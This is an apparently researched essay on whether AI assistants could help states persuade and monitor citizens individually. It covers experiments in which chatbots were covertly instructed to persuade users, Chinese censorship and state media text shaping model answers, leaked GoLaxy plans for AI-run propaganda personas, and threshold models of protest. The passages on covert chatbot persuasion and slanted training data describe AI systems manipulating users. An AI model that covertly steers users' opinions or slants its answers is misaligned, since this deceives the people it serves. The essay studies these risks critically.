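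People were far more aware of persuasion in the open conversation. Their ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them were 1.55 standard deviations higher than those of control participants, whose chatbot talked about autumn. They still changed their minds, which fits the earlier finding that suspicion weakens a chatbot's effect but does not eliminate it.

### Why the true effect could be smaller or larger

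Velez and colleagues give reasons to think that covert persuasion would usually work even less well than it did here. Opinions on a more divisive issue, or in an important election, would be harder to change. The payments and the suggested economic topics probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. Other political subjects also came up less often than economic problems, which featured in 1.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

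They also give reasons why a determined company might do better. They told the chatbot to be subtle, changed only its instructions instead of using post-training to make it more persuasive, and did not have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the service for just four weeks before the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

### Five days of personal advice

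People might accept more of what an assistant tells them as they become more attached to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how this attachment develops and whether it depends on personal information. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

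In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close they felt or how competent and useful they found it. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know its user may feel intrusive. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing in its memory on the first day, so the wording of its instructions may have been the cause.

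The study did not test persuasion, and the researchers set the daily topic. It also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from participants getting used to the study. Still, it suggests that regular use might be enough to make an assistant feel trustworthy, without a regime needing a model of each citizen.

Trust does not guarantee influence, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human one or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing, but their donations were no different.

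An assistant might be more useful to a regime for monitoring people than for persuading them. In the DeepMind study, people revealed more personal details each day, and the increase was fastest when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The covert group in the eight-week experiment had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person. Only a few gave the chatbot a chance to make its argument, but a state could have searched all of them for clues about people's beliefs.

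### The shortage of attention

The eight-week experiment fits well with Jennifer Pan's doubt that persuasion in experiments will carry over to ordinary life. She told Truex that AI may reduce the cost of producing information to zero, but people's attention remains limited, and in a real election all the parties would use the same tools to compete for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect if the conversation were the main expense.

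Campaigns have had trouble getting people to talk to their chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Foreign propagandists have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five, and none gained a real audience.

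Pan makes an exception for the case where people come to rely on a few models for their knowledge of the world, because whoever controlled those models would have a lot of influence. Her colleague Molly Roberts compares this to the time when a few television channels supplied most people's information. She points out that China can block ChatGPT and control the models that most of its citizens use instead.

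### Which obstacles a state could remove

A state could make people use its assistant, as China did with health codes during the pandemic, but doubling the number of conversations about topics like recipes would add only a few remarks about policy. The participants in the eight-week experiment already used the chatbot regularly, but their conversations gave it few chances to bring up policy.

The state could get round this by choosing the topic. A school could tell pupils to research a new law with the official assistant, or a ministry could make it part of staff training. This would resemble the social media test, in which a hidden instruction had a moderate effect. But assigning the topic would also make the persuasion much easier to recognise, since citizens of a dictatorship would probably guess why they had to discuss the law. Truex mentions his unpublished study of the *People's Daily*,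 the Communist Party's newspaper. His impression is that Chinese readers know it is propaganda and allow for the bias. Pupils might discount the assistant's answers in the same way, and type whatever let them finish the assignment fastest.

Closing rival channels would deal with part of Pan's objection, because no opposition party would be competing for attention. It might also make the effect of the assistant's arguments last longer, since people would hear fewer replies to them. The American experiment cannot show how much difference this would make, because its participants could read whatever they liked. A censor also cannot make people interested in politics, and they could still use the assistant only for other subjects, such as football.

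Losing customers would matter less to a state than to a company, particularly if the state's assistant were the only one available. A state could also ban the independent audits that Velez and colleagues recommend for detecting slanted answers. It could therefore slant the assistant's answers on every political subject instead of one, which would give it many more chances to persuade users. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

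But people who cannot leave can still stop confiding in the assistant, and they would probably tell it less the more openly it argued for the government. A regime might therefore have to choose between using the assistant to persuade people and using it to learn about them.

The effect of time is the hardest factor to judge. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations, covert persuasion would take about 85 weeks to match one open conversation. The weekly surveys give no reason to expect such steady growth, and nobody knows whether the first effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up when it proved so small. Amodei's prediction concerns a far more capable AI that has known its user for years. No experiment appears to have run nearly that long or used an assistant that people deeply trusted. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was larger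 among people who trusted the service than among those who did not (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

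## What China has built to reach citizens individually

China's government has removed several obstacles that covert persuasion faces in an open society. It blocks foreign chatbots, limits what domestic ones may say, and pays companies to monitor and steer social media. There is no public evidence that it has combined these powers into a system that models each citizen and sends each a tailored message. The closest description of such a system is in leaked files from a company called GoLaxy, and much of it is sales talk.

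### The party's study app

In 2019 the Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app whose name means roughly "study to strengthen the nation". It teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and shows users articles from official sources. According to Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the party's Publicity Department.

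Users earn points for reading articles, watching videos and passing quizzes. Newspapers reported in 2019 that some party branches, schools and employers set daily targets, asked for screenshots of people's scores and criticised those who fell behind. Programmers soon wrote scripts that earned points automatically.

The party could therefore make people open the app but not pay attention to it. Like the points in Meritown's social credit scheme, the scores measured compliance rather than loyalty. As far as outsiders know, the app does not choose articles to address an individual reader's doubts.

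### Rules for chatbots

China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI ban content that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Jennifer Pan told Truex that after the rules came out, Chinese models stopped answering questions about people and events that the government already censored elsewhere. The government sets the standard and leaves companies to meet it, as it has long done with social media.

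Reporters Without Borders gave more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. All three followed the official line on China's political system and territorial claims, and switching to English, French or Japanese made almost no difference. None gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, then deleted the whole answer as soon as it reached "Liu".

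A misleading answer is harder for users to spot than a deletion like this. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, distinguishes censorship, which withholds information, from "information guidance", which selects what people hear. They tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models, and found guidance in all of them. It remained even in versions of DeepSeek whose developers had removed the refusals. In one case of guidance, Reporters Without Borders questioned DeepSeek during a July 2025 scandal over lead poisoning in hundreds of children. DeepSeek answered that the government was already investigating, and its answer about who was responsible was vague.

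The tests are good evidence of censorship and propaganda, but they found no tailoring to individual users. Reporters Without Borders got almost identical answers on sensitive subjects however it phrased the questions. It used test accounts, though, so it could not have detected answers that depended on years of conversation with one user.

### State media in the training data

The Chinese government also influences chatbots that it does not regulate. Language models learn from text on the internet, and state media publish a great deal of it for free. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo. They searched for long word sequences from these articles in CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models.

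They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of the dataset. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the search term. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that filtered out those sites would still train on most of this material.

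To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on little Chinese text and trained it further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles answered no and described China as a "people's democracy".

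Commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Waight and colleagues found the same with the newest models available when they published. They also found that, across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own country's language if the country had less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment makes a causal explanation more plausible.

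Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, though governments could exploit it deliberately. It is also not tailored to individuals, because everyone who asks in Chinese gets answers shaped by the same articles. The study measured the content of models' answers, not whether readers believe them. Still, a Chinese citizen who gets around the block on ChatGPT to find an independent view may get a more favorable one than an English speaker would.

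### Fewer sources to control

Molly Roberts, who also worked on this study, sees a political risk in people again relying on a few sources of information, which she compares to the era of a few television channels. Critics then complained that the mass media had too much influence and were easy to co-opt, and Roberts sees the same weakness in AI. People with technical skills can find other models, but she expects most people in China to use DeepSeek.

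If Roberts is right, the method of tailoring would change too. She points out that a government might become very good at targeting social media posts at individuals, and then find that people had stopped reading social media and were asking AI instead. The AI would have to do the targeting, so the government would need to co-opt whoever ran it. China already has legal power over its AI companies, and their conversation records would be valuable for modeling each citizen. This is an inference about what China could do, and nobody has shown that it uses chatbots this way.

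Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, which Pan sees as a partial safeguard. People can retrain these models to remove some of the political restrictions, and can run them without a company watching. This is less reassuring because Colville and colleagues found guidance in uncensored models, so a user may remove the refusals and not notice the slant that remains. Roberts is unsure how long the concentration will last, because more companies may start to compete.

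### The public opinion industry

The Chinese government relies on a large market of private contractors on social media. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces the market's growth to a 2016 directive that required government bodies at every level to respond promptly to outbreaks of online criticism. Police forces, courts, hospitals and universities now routinely buy services that track what people say about them and warn of trouble. Public procurement records confirm many of these purchases, so this part of the system is much better documented than any use of AI for persuasion.

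The same industry sells "smart commenting" systems, which mostly manage human commenters. Administrators use them to assign tasks, hand out talking points, time the comments and check who has done the work. The commenters include government employees and volunteers, among them a part-time network of 20 million people organised by the Communist Youth League. They try to steer or drown out whole discussions, so they do not need to know anything about individual readers.

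Companies are now adding language models to these products. Ohlberg found that most systems depended on human operators and that fully autonomous ones still seemed to be largely in testing in April 2026.

### What GoLaxy said it could do

GoLaxy is one company in this industry. An institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, and it says it analyses public opinion for businesses and the government. In August 2025, The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* reported on its internal documents, which an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security released nearly 400 pages of them on 8 September. Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

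The documents promote a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of them by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoPro has four parts, and the evidence that each one worked varies a great deal:

| Part | GoLaxy's claim | Evidence |
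|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Follows political events and the mood on social media | A report on one week of Taiwanese politics, covering 634,448 online items |
| Finding targets | Picks out influential people | Lists and profiles of named people |
| Writing content | Produces and restyles text for particular audiences | No examples of personalised conversations |
| Distribution | Runs hundreds of humanlike accounts that post and comment automatically | Four accounts that Doublethink Lab confidently attributes to GoLaxy |

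GoLaxy builds psychological profiles from social media and tailors its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, according to *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who studied the leak and wrote the essay, say that fake people run by AI can then talk to the target and adapt as the conversation goes on. This would be very close to a full loop of observing a person, intervening and observing the response. But they acknowledge that the leaked documents contain no specific examples of these conversations.

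Some of this is also inference. In the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein explains that GoLaxy had been using traditional neural networks, an older kind of AI. He and Benson extrapolated a move to generative AI from partnerships they found on the company's website, including one with DeepSeek. DeepSeek released R1, the model that GoLaxy's platform uses, in January 2025, well after most of the documents that carry dates. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes personas "handcrafted for a single target" as already at work, but Goldstein says in the same article that they are "in theory, tailored to the individual".

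### Whom GoLaxy profiled

GoLaxy had 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. The files recorded details such as party, career, birthplace, education and religion (Taipei Times, 2026). The company also had profiles of over 5,000 social media accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant of Taiwan. It claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures.

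None of this amounts to a model of each Taiwanese citizen. A household register can help identify someone, but it doesn't show what would change their mind. The detailed files cover prominent people, whose opinions are mostly public.

GoLaxy's plans for tailoring were fairly crude too. It planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. It also planned to create at least 100 fake people who could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, in ten scripted scenarios. These plans are closer to the microtargeting of an ordinary election campaign than to a separate strategy for each citizen.

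### Hong Kong and Taiwan

GoLaxy claimed to have used its methods in Hong Kong in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law that suppressed political dissent. It said it had filtered 180,000 Twitter accounts down to about 3,000 key people and more than 100 opinion leaders. According to Goldstein and Benson, it then used fake accounts to "correct" what it saw as lies about the law. The documents do not show how effective this was. Nor does the outcome in Hong Kong, because Beijing could impose the law and arrest its opponents whatever people on Twitter thought.

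In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages to exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had used GoPro to write and send tailored propaganda automatically. Lai, the candidate Beijing opposed, won the election, but his party lost its majority in parliament. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the campaign had any effect.

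In an earlier campaign during the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's covid policies, partly to increase public support for zero-covid. The New York Times concluded that the campaign did not seem to have made much difference.

GoLaxy denies having built a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denies doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It also says it is independent of the government, which is hard to believe, since it removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. Former US officials also said that American spy agencies had confirmed its work for China's Ministry of State Security. But close ties to the security services show only that the government was interested in the product, not that it worked.

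The documents describe practical problems. GoLaxy struggled to create convincing Facebook accounts and was short of money. To avoid detection, each fake person had to post from one device, with a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, which made the operation harder to expand. The company called Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments". Chinese platforms would be easier because they have no reason to look for the government's own accounts, but GoLaxy would still need messages that changed people's minds.

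### Tailored harassment of critics

OpenAI has published the best evidence that Chinese police target people individually. It bans accounts that misuse ChatGPT and reports what their users asked for. These reports cover only people who chose an American chatbot unavailable in China, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in contrasting its "democratic AI" with China's. But its investigators could check some of the users' claims against public posts.

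OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

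Some tactics were tailored to particular people:

| What the user reported | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Spreading false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone | A 2023 news report on such posts, and an X account with an obituary |
| Provoking the critic Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filing thousands of complaints about his replies | X had restricted his account, but OpenAI could not confirm why |
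| Creating fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents | Five accounts imitating Hui Bo, all created on the same day |
| Posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing that could confirm or disprove it |

This closely resembles what the Stasi called Zersetzung. In both cases, the aim was to exhaust and isolate critics, not to win them over, and the work took a great deal of labour. The user also described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The user said that teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, which OpenAI could not confirm, and referred to using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing.

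The operations seem to have harassed some individuals effectively even though few other people saw the posts. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped altogether, which is plausible for people facing threats to their families. The operations did badly as propaganda for a wider audience. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 per cent, got over 300 shares or comments.

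Other users asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one, probably connected to a government body, who asked for a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. It would have compared transport bookings with police records, much as the policing platform in Xinjiang combined data to flag people. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built or used the travel warning system. Another user asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funding.

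OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts about them. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but not on how to collect it. Users of a separate group of accounts, who probably worked for a contractor to provincial governments, asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI traced to these accounts got little or no response.

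### Whether propaganda persuades people in China

Political scientists disagree about whether propaganda changes people's beliefs or works mainly as a threat, by showing people who don't believe it how powerful the state is. If it is mostly a threat, tailoring the arguments to each person may be unnecessary. Experiments in China suggest that both the style of propaganda and what people think their neighbours believe can matter.

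Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, studied propaganda that borrows from entertainment by using a chatty tone, emojis, films and music. They analysed seven million posts from 96 state media and government accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that this style became much more common between 2009 and 2023. They then ran two experiments with about 8,700 Chinese participants.

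Unlike most persuasion experiments, these also measured what happened when people could stop reading or watching. Soft propaganda had a negligible effect on people who had to look at it. Its effect was negative when people could leave, because it put off some who would have chosen to read serious news. It did not attract a bigger audience, increase political knowledge, or make people warmer towards the government or more tolerant of misinformation.

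This makes it less likely that a state could overcome scarce attention just by making propaganda more entertaining. It also suggests a modest use for tailoring. If light content drives away serious readers, a platform could show them serious articles and show the light ones to everyone else. Ordinary recommendation software can already learn what people like to read, and the platform would not need to know whether they are loyal. Zhang and Liu did not test this approach, and readers who stayed would not necessarily be persuaded.

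Propaganda did affect behaviour in another experiment, reported in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026). Chinese participants watched short videos about a proposed public security law and could then send feedback to the government. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced the share willing to send critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42 per cent. Videos criticising the law raised it by 6.6 points, or 58 per cent. These figures imply that about 11 per cent of the control group were willing to send critical feedback, compared with 7 per cent after a nationalist video and 18 per cent after a critical one.

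The critical videos had a slightly larger effect than the nationalist ones. Blocking criticism may therefore be at least as useful to a government as producing good propaganda, and China can already block criticism without knowing anything about individual viewers. But the experiment measured only short-run effects, and sending critical feedback is much less risky than protesting.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told participants how many other people had a negative view of those who criticised the law. The videos then had no effect on willingness to send feedback, which suggests that they had worked largely by changing people's guesses about what others thought. Viewers may have held back criticism because they expected disapproval, whether or not they had come to like the law.

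None of the videos was tailored to individual viewers. A platform that controlled each person's feed could show a potential critic mostly nationalist comments, so that the critic felt alone. But in the follow-up, the videos stopped working once people had direct information about what others thought, which suggests a weakness in this approach. A government that relied on such videos would have good reason to suppress independent opinion polls.

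## How stopping a few people can stop a protest

Tailored messages may have little effect on average but still matter, as Molly Roberts told Truex, "for a few people who are really important". A protest can depend on a few people because many will join a crowd but not start one. If a regime could persuade the first protesters to stay at home, everyone else might stay at home too. An effect too small to detect in a survey experiment could therefore prevent a protest. This is probably the best argument that tailored control differs in kind from mass propaganda.

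### Granovetter's thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number or share of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Joining a riot, for example, gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

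In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are standing in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they join in, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

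### An example with twenty people

Suppose that a town has 20 potential protesters, two at each threshold from 0 to 9. The two with a threshold of 0, the starters, go out first. Their presence brings out the four people with thresholds of 1 and 2, which makes six. Six protesters are enough for everyone with a threshold of up to 6, which makes 14, and then the last six join. The regime can try to prevent this in several ways:

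| What the regime does | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Keeps both starters at home | 0 |
| Keeps only one starter at home | 19 |
| Raises one person's threshold by 1 in each pair | 20 |
| Raises everyone's threshold by 1 | 0 |
| Raises everyone's threshold by 1, except for one starter | 20 |

Targeting both starters keeps 20 people at home by changing only two people's plans, but missing one starter achieves almost nothing. A broadcast that makes everyone slightly more cautious works just as well if it reaches both starters, and the regime does not need to know who they are. The large effect comes from the way protests grow, which mass propaganda can also exploit.

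The later the regime acts, the more people it must keep at home. Once both starters are on the street, the regime must keep all four people with thresholds of 1 or 2 at home to stop the protest at two people. In general, stopping it at *n* people means keeping *n* + 2 at home, because 2(*n* + 1) people have thresholds of *n* or less and all but *n* of them must stay away.

Stopping every starter is harder in a bigger town. In a town of 200 people, with 20 at each threshold, a regime with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each starter would have only a 12 per cent chance of stopping all 20 (0.9 to the power of 20). If it missed one, 181 people would protest.

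The regime could approach more people, but then it would no longer be targeting a few. Suppose that the people who would start a protest are the most hostile 1 per cent of a city's adults, and that the regime's model scores correlate at 0.6 with real hostility, about what the best simulations achieve on survey questions. To reach nine in ten of those people, the regime would have to approach roughly 29 per cent of all adults.

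Real protests often depend less than this on whether the regime misses one person. The police can remove a lone protester within minutes, and most of the town may never hear about it. People also respond more to friends than to strangers. When Granovetter added friendships to simulations of the original 100-person crowd, the most common result was a single rioter. A protest with only one person at each threshold is fragile, and having two at each makes it much sturdier.

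If only a few people matter and the regime knows who they are, ordinary police can visit them, which weakens the claim that AI is needed. The Stasi had more than enough staff to watch the 2,500 activists on its list. AI would add something new if it could find protest starters whom the police could not, or deal with them when there were too many for the police to visit.

### Kuran and the surprise of 1989

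In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published months before the Berlin Wall opened, Timur Kuran (1989) used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise people. In his theory, people deciding which side to support in public weigh the discomfort of hiding their real opinion against the greater rewards and fewer punishments that come with supporting the larger side. The people who dislike the government most find hiding their opinion hardest, so they switch to the opposition first. Each switch makes the opposition look bigger, which can persuade others to switch.

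Two countries can look equally calm while one is much closer to revolution. In two of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government. In the first, people will start switching sides only if they come to believe that more than half the population supports the opposition. In the second, they will start if they believe that more than a fifth does, and then everyone switches.

Kuran also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. This supports Roberts's point but suggests different targets, since a regime might gain more from keeping a few hundred officers loyal than from identifying every discontented student.

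In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989. East Europeans had hidden their discontent so well that even they misjudged whether an uprising could succeed, so their governments seemed invincible until the cascade began.

The example with 20 people shows why the Stasi's knowledge of activists could not prevent this. Suppose the police have correctly identified and locked up both starters, and then news arrives that Soviet troops will not intervene. If the news lowers everyone's threshold by 1, the two people who would have been second become starters, and all 18 people still free protest.

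### Why thresholds are hard to know

Granovetter says that thresholds are difficult to measure with confidence before people act. A person's threshold also depends on the situation, so it can differ from one riot to the next. When a large police force arrives, joining becomes more dangerous, but it can also become more attractive to people with a certain ideology.

People may not know their own thresholds, and even leaders can be badly wrong about everyone else's. Kuran describes how Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the Shah's fall but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, his lieutenants were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired in April. The Shah left Iran in January 1979, though a CIA study in September 1977 had called the country an island of stability. Better files on individuals might have helped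 the CIA, but they could hardly have recorded decisions that people had not yet made.

An early test by David Dozier, reported by Granovetter, shows how accurate the predictions need to be. Dozier had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages began using family planning. He estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict what happened in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary methods when his estimates explained less than half the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. Explaining half corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is higher than the best simulations achieved on survey answers. Some of the characteristics may have been consequences of family planning, which would have made the thresholds look easier to predict than they were.

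Unlike Dozier, a modern police state could use phone records and cameras to work out the order in which people arrived at a small demonstration, which gives a rough measure of each person's threshold that day. This would be more useful than a general loyalty score. But the police could learn little from it about people who have never protested, and it would go out of date when circumstances changed.

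New starters can also appear by chance. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people in Granovetter's model occasionally act against their thresholds. They simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When people deviated about 3 per cent of the time, practically all the groups did. Outcomes in groups of ten remained unpredictable and depended much more on whether the right instigators were present.

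A rate of three per cent is far too high for a country where protesters go to prison, but a much smaller rate can matter if the regime has to keep the streets quiet for years. Suppose that both starters in the 20-person town are at home, and that each of the other 18 people has a one in 10,000 chance on any day of going out alone, perhaps after a relative's arrest. The chance that somebody does so within a year is 48 per cent, and if the others see it, they all join. Keeping known starters at home therefore works better for stopping a march planned for Saturday than for preventing unrest indefinitely.

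### When people cannot see the crowd first

In Granovetter's model, protesters watch one another and join in turn. In another group of models, people decide at the same time, so they have to guess how strong the regime is and how many others will turn out. Each person has a private impression of the regime's strength, and the regime falls if enough people attack it.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, use a model of this type in which a share *α* of the population always protests. Everyone else protests if success seems likely enough to justify the cost *c*, measured against a gain of 1 from success. The regime's strength is the share of the population it would take to overthrow it. Without propaganda, their equations reduce to a simple rule. The regime survives if its strength is above

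1 − *c*(1 − *α*).

If the cost of protest, *c*, is 0.5 and 5 per cent of people always protest, the regime needs a strength above 0.525. Removing all of these committed protesters lowers the requirement only to 0.5. Raising *c* to 0.6 for everyone else instead lowers it to 0.43. In this model a few committed people have a small effect, roughly proportional to their number, and a regime gains more from deterring everybody. Roberts's argument therefore depends on whether potential protesters wait to see who goes first.

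Mass propaganda can also work in such models, even on people who know that the regime lies. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond 2007), the regime can secretly make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens are perfectly rational and expect this, but they cannot tell exactly how much propaganda has shaped their own impression. Their impressions also differ, which makes it hard for them to coordinate. If their private information is precise enough, the propaganda raises the regime's chances of survival without any tailored messages.

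Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume instead that citizens take what they hear at face value, which probably overstates the power of propaganda. Even under that assumption, a regime close to collapse does best to produce none, because propaganda then costs more than it gains. The opposition leader keeps campaigning because there is much to gain from a small push.

### Separate messages or one public message

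*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies how a sender with inside information should persuade a group when each person can receive a different message. The answer depends on whether each extra person persuaded is worth more or less to the sender than the last. If each is worth more, the sender should persuade people together as far as possible, which leaves less reason to tell them different things.

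A small example shows why. A regime is strong one time in three and weak otherwise, and only the regime knows which. Two citizens will stay at home if they think the chance that it is strong is at least one half. A strong regime always tells them it is strong. A weak one can make the same claim half the time, because the claim will then be true in half the cases where they hear it. If it lied more often, the claim would no longer keep them at home.

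Suppose first that a protest against a weak regime succeeds only if both citizens come. With one public message, the weak regime fools both citizens half the time and falls the other half. With separate messages, it can tell just one of them, chosen at random each time, that it is strong. Each citizen still hears the lie only half the time, so whoever hears it still believes it and stays at home, and the protest always fails.

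Now suppose that a single protester is enough to bring the regime down. It has to fool both citizens at once, so separate messages have no advantage. The chances that a weak regime survives are:

| A successful protest needs | One public message | Best separate messages | The same separate messages, if citizens compare notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both citizens | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Either citizen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

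The first row resembles a general strike that fails unless most workers join. The regime can discourage different workers at different times and never has to fool them all. The second row resembles the town with two starters, where the regime has to stop both. When a protest depends on a few people, the regime therefore has a reason to target them, but not necessarily to tell them different things.

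Separate messages lose their advantage in the first row if the citizens tell each other what they heard. When one has heard that the regime is strong and the other has not, both learn that it is weak, and they protest. The weak regime would have done better with a public message, because both citizens would have heard the same thing. The bank depositors in Zhengzhou similarly told each other about their red health codes.

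A regime that relies on separate messages therefore has to restrict what citizens can learn from one another. Communist Czechoslovakia did this with opinion research. According to Kuran, every issue of the government's bulletin on public opinion carried a warning that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

The example assumes that citizens know how often the regime lies and that the regime sticks to that rate. In practice, a frightened government would be tempted to claim strength every time. The example also assumes that both citizens have the same doubts. If one fears prison and the other fears losing a scholarship, separate messages could work better even when the regime has to keep both from protesting.

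### What happens when organisers are missing

Several revolutions began while their best-known leaders were in exile. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The tsar fell within weeks. According to Kuran, the revolutionaries in the capital were not prepared for it either. Khomeini directed the Iranian movement from abroad. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) observes that the Arab uprisings lacked a strong, organised opposition in their early stages. The people who start a protest may thus be quite different from those who have organised an opposition for years, and the police can easily list only the second group.

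Organisers can still matter as a source of information. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change what the public believes about how widespread anti-government feeling is. Stopping such a group early would remove a few people from the street and also leave other citizens thinking they were alone in opposing the government.

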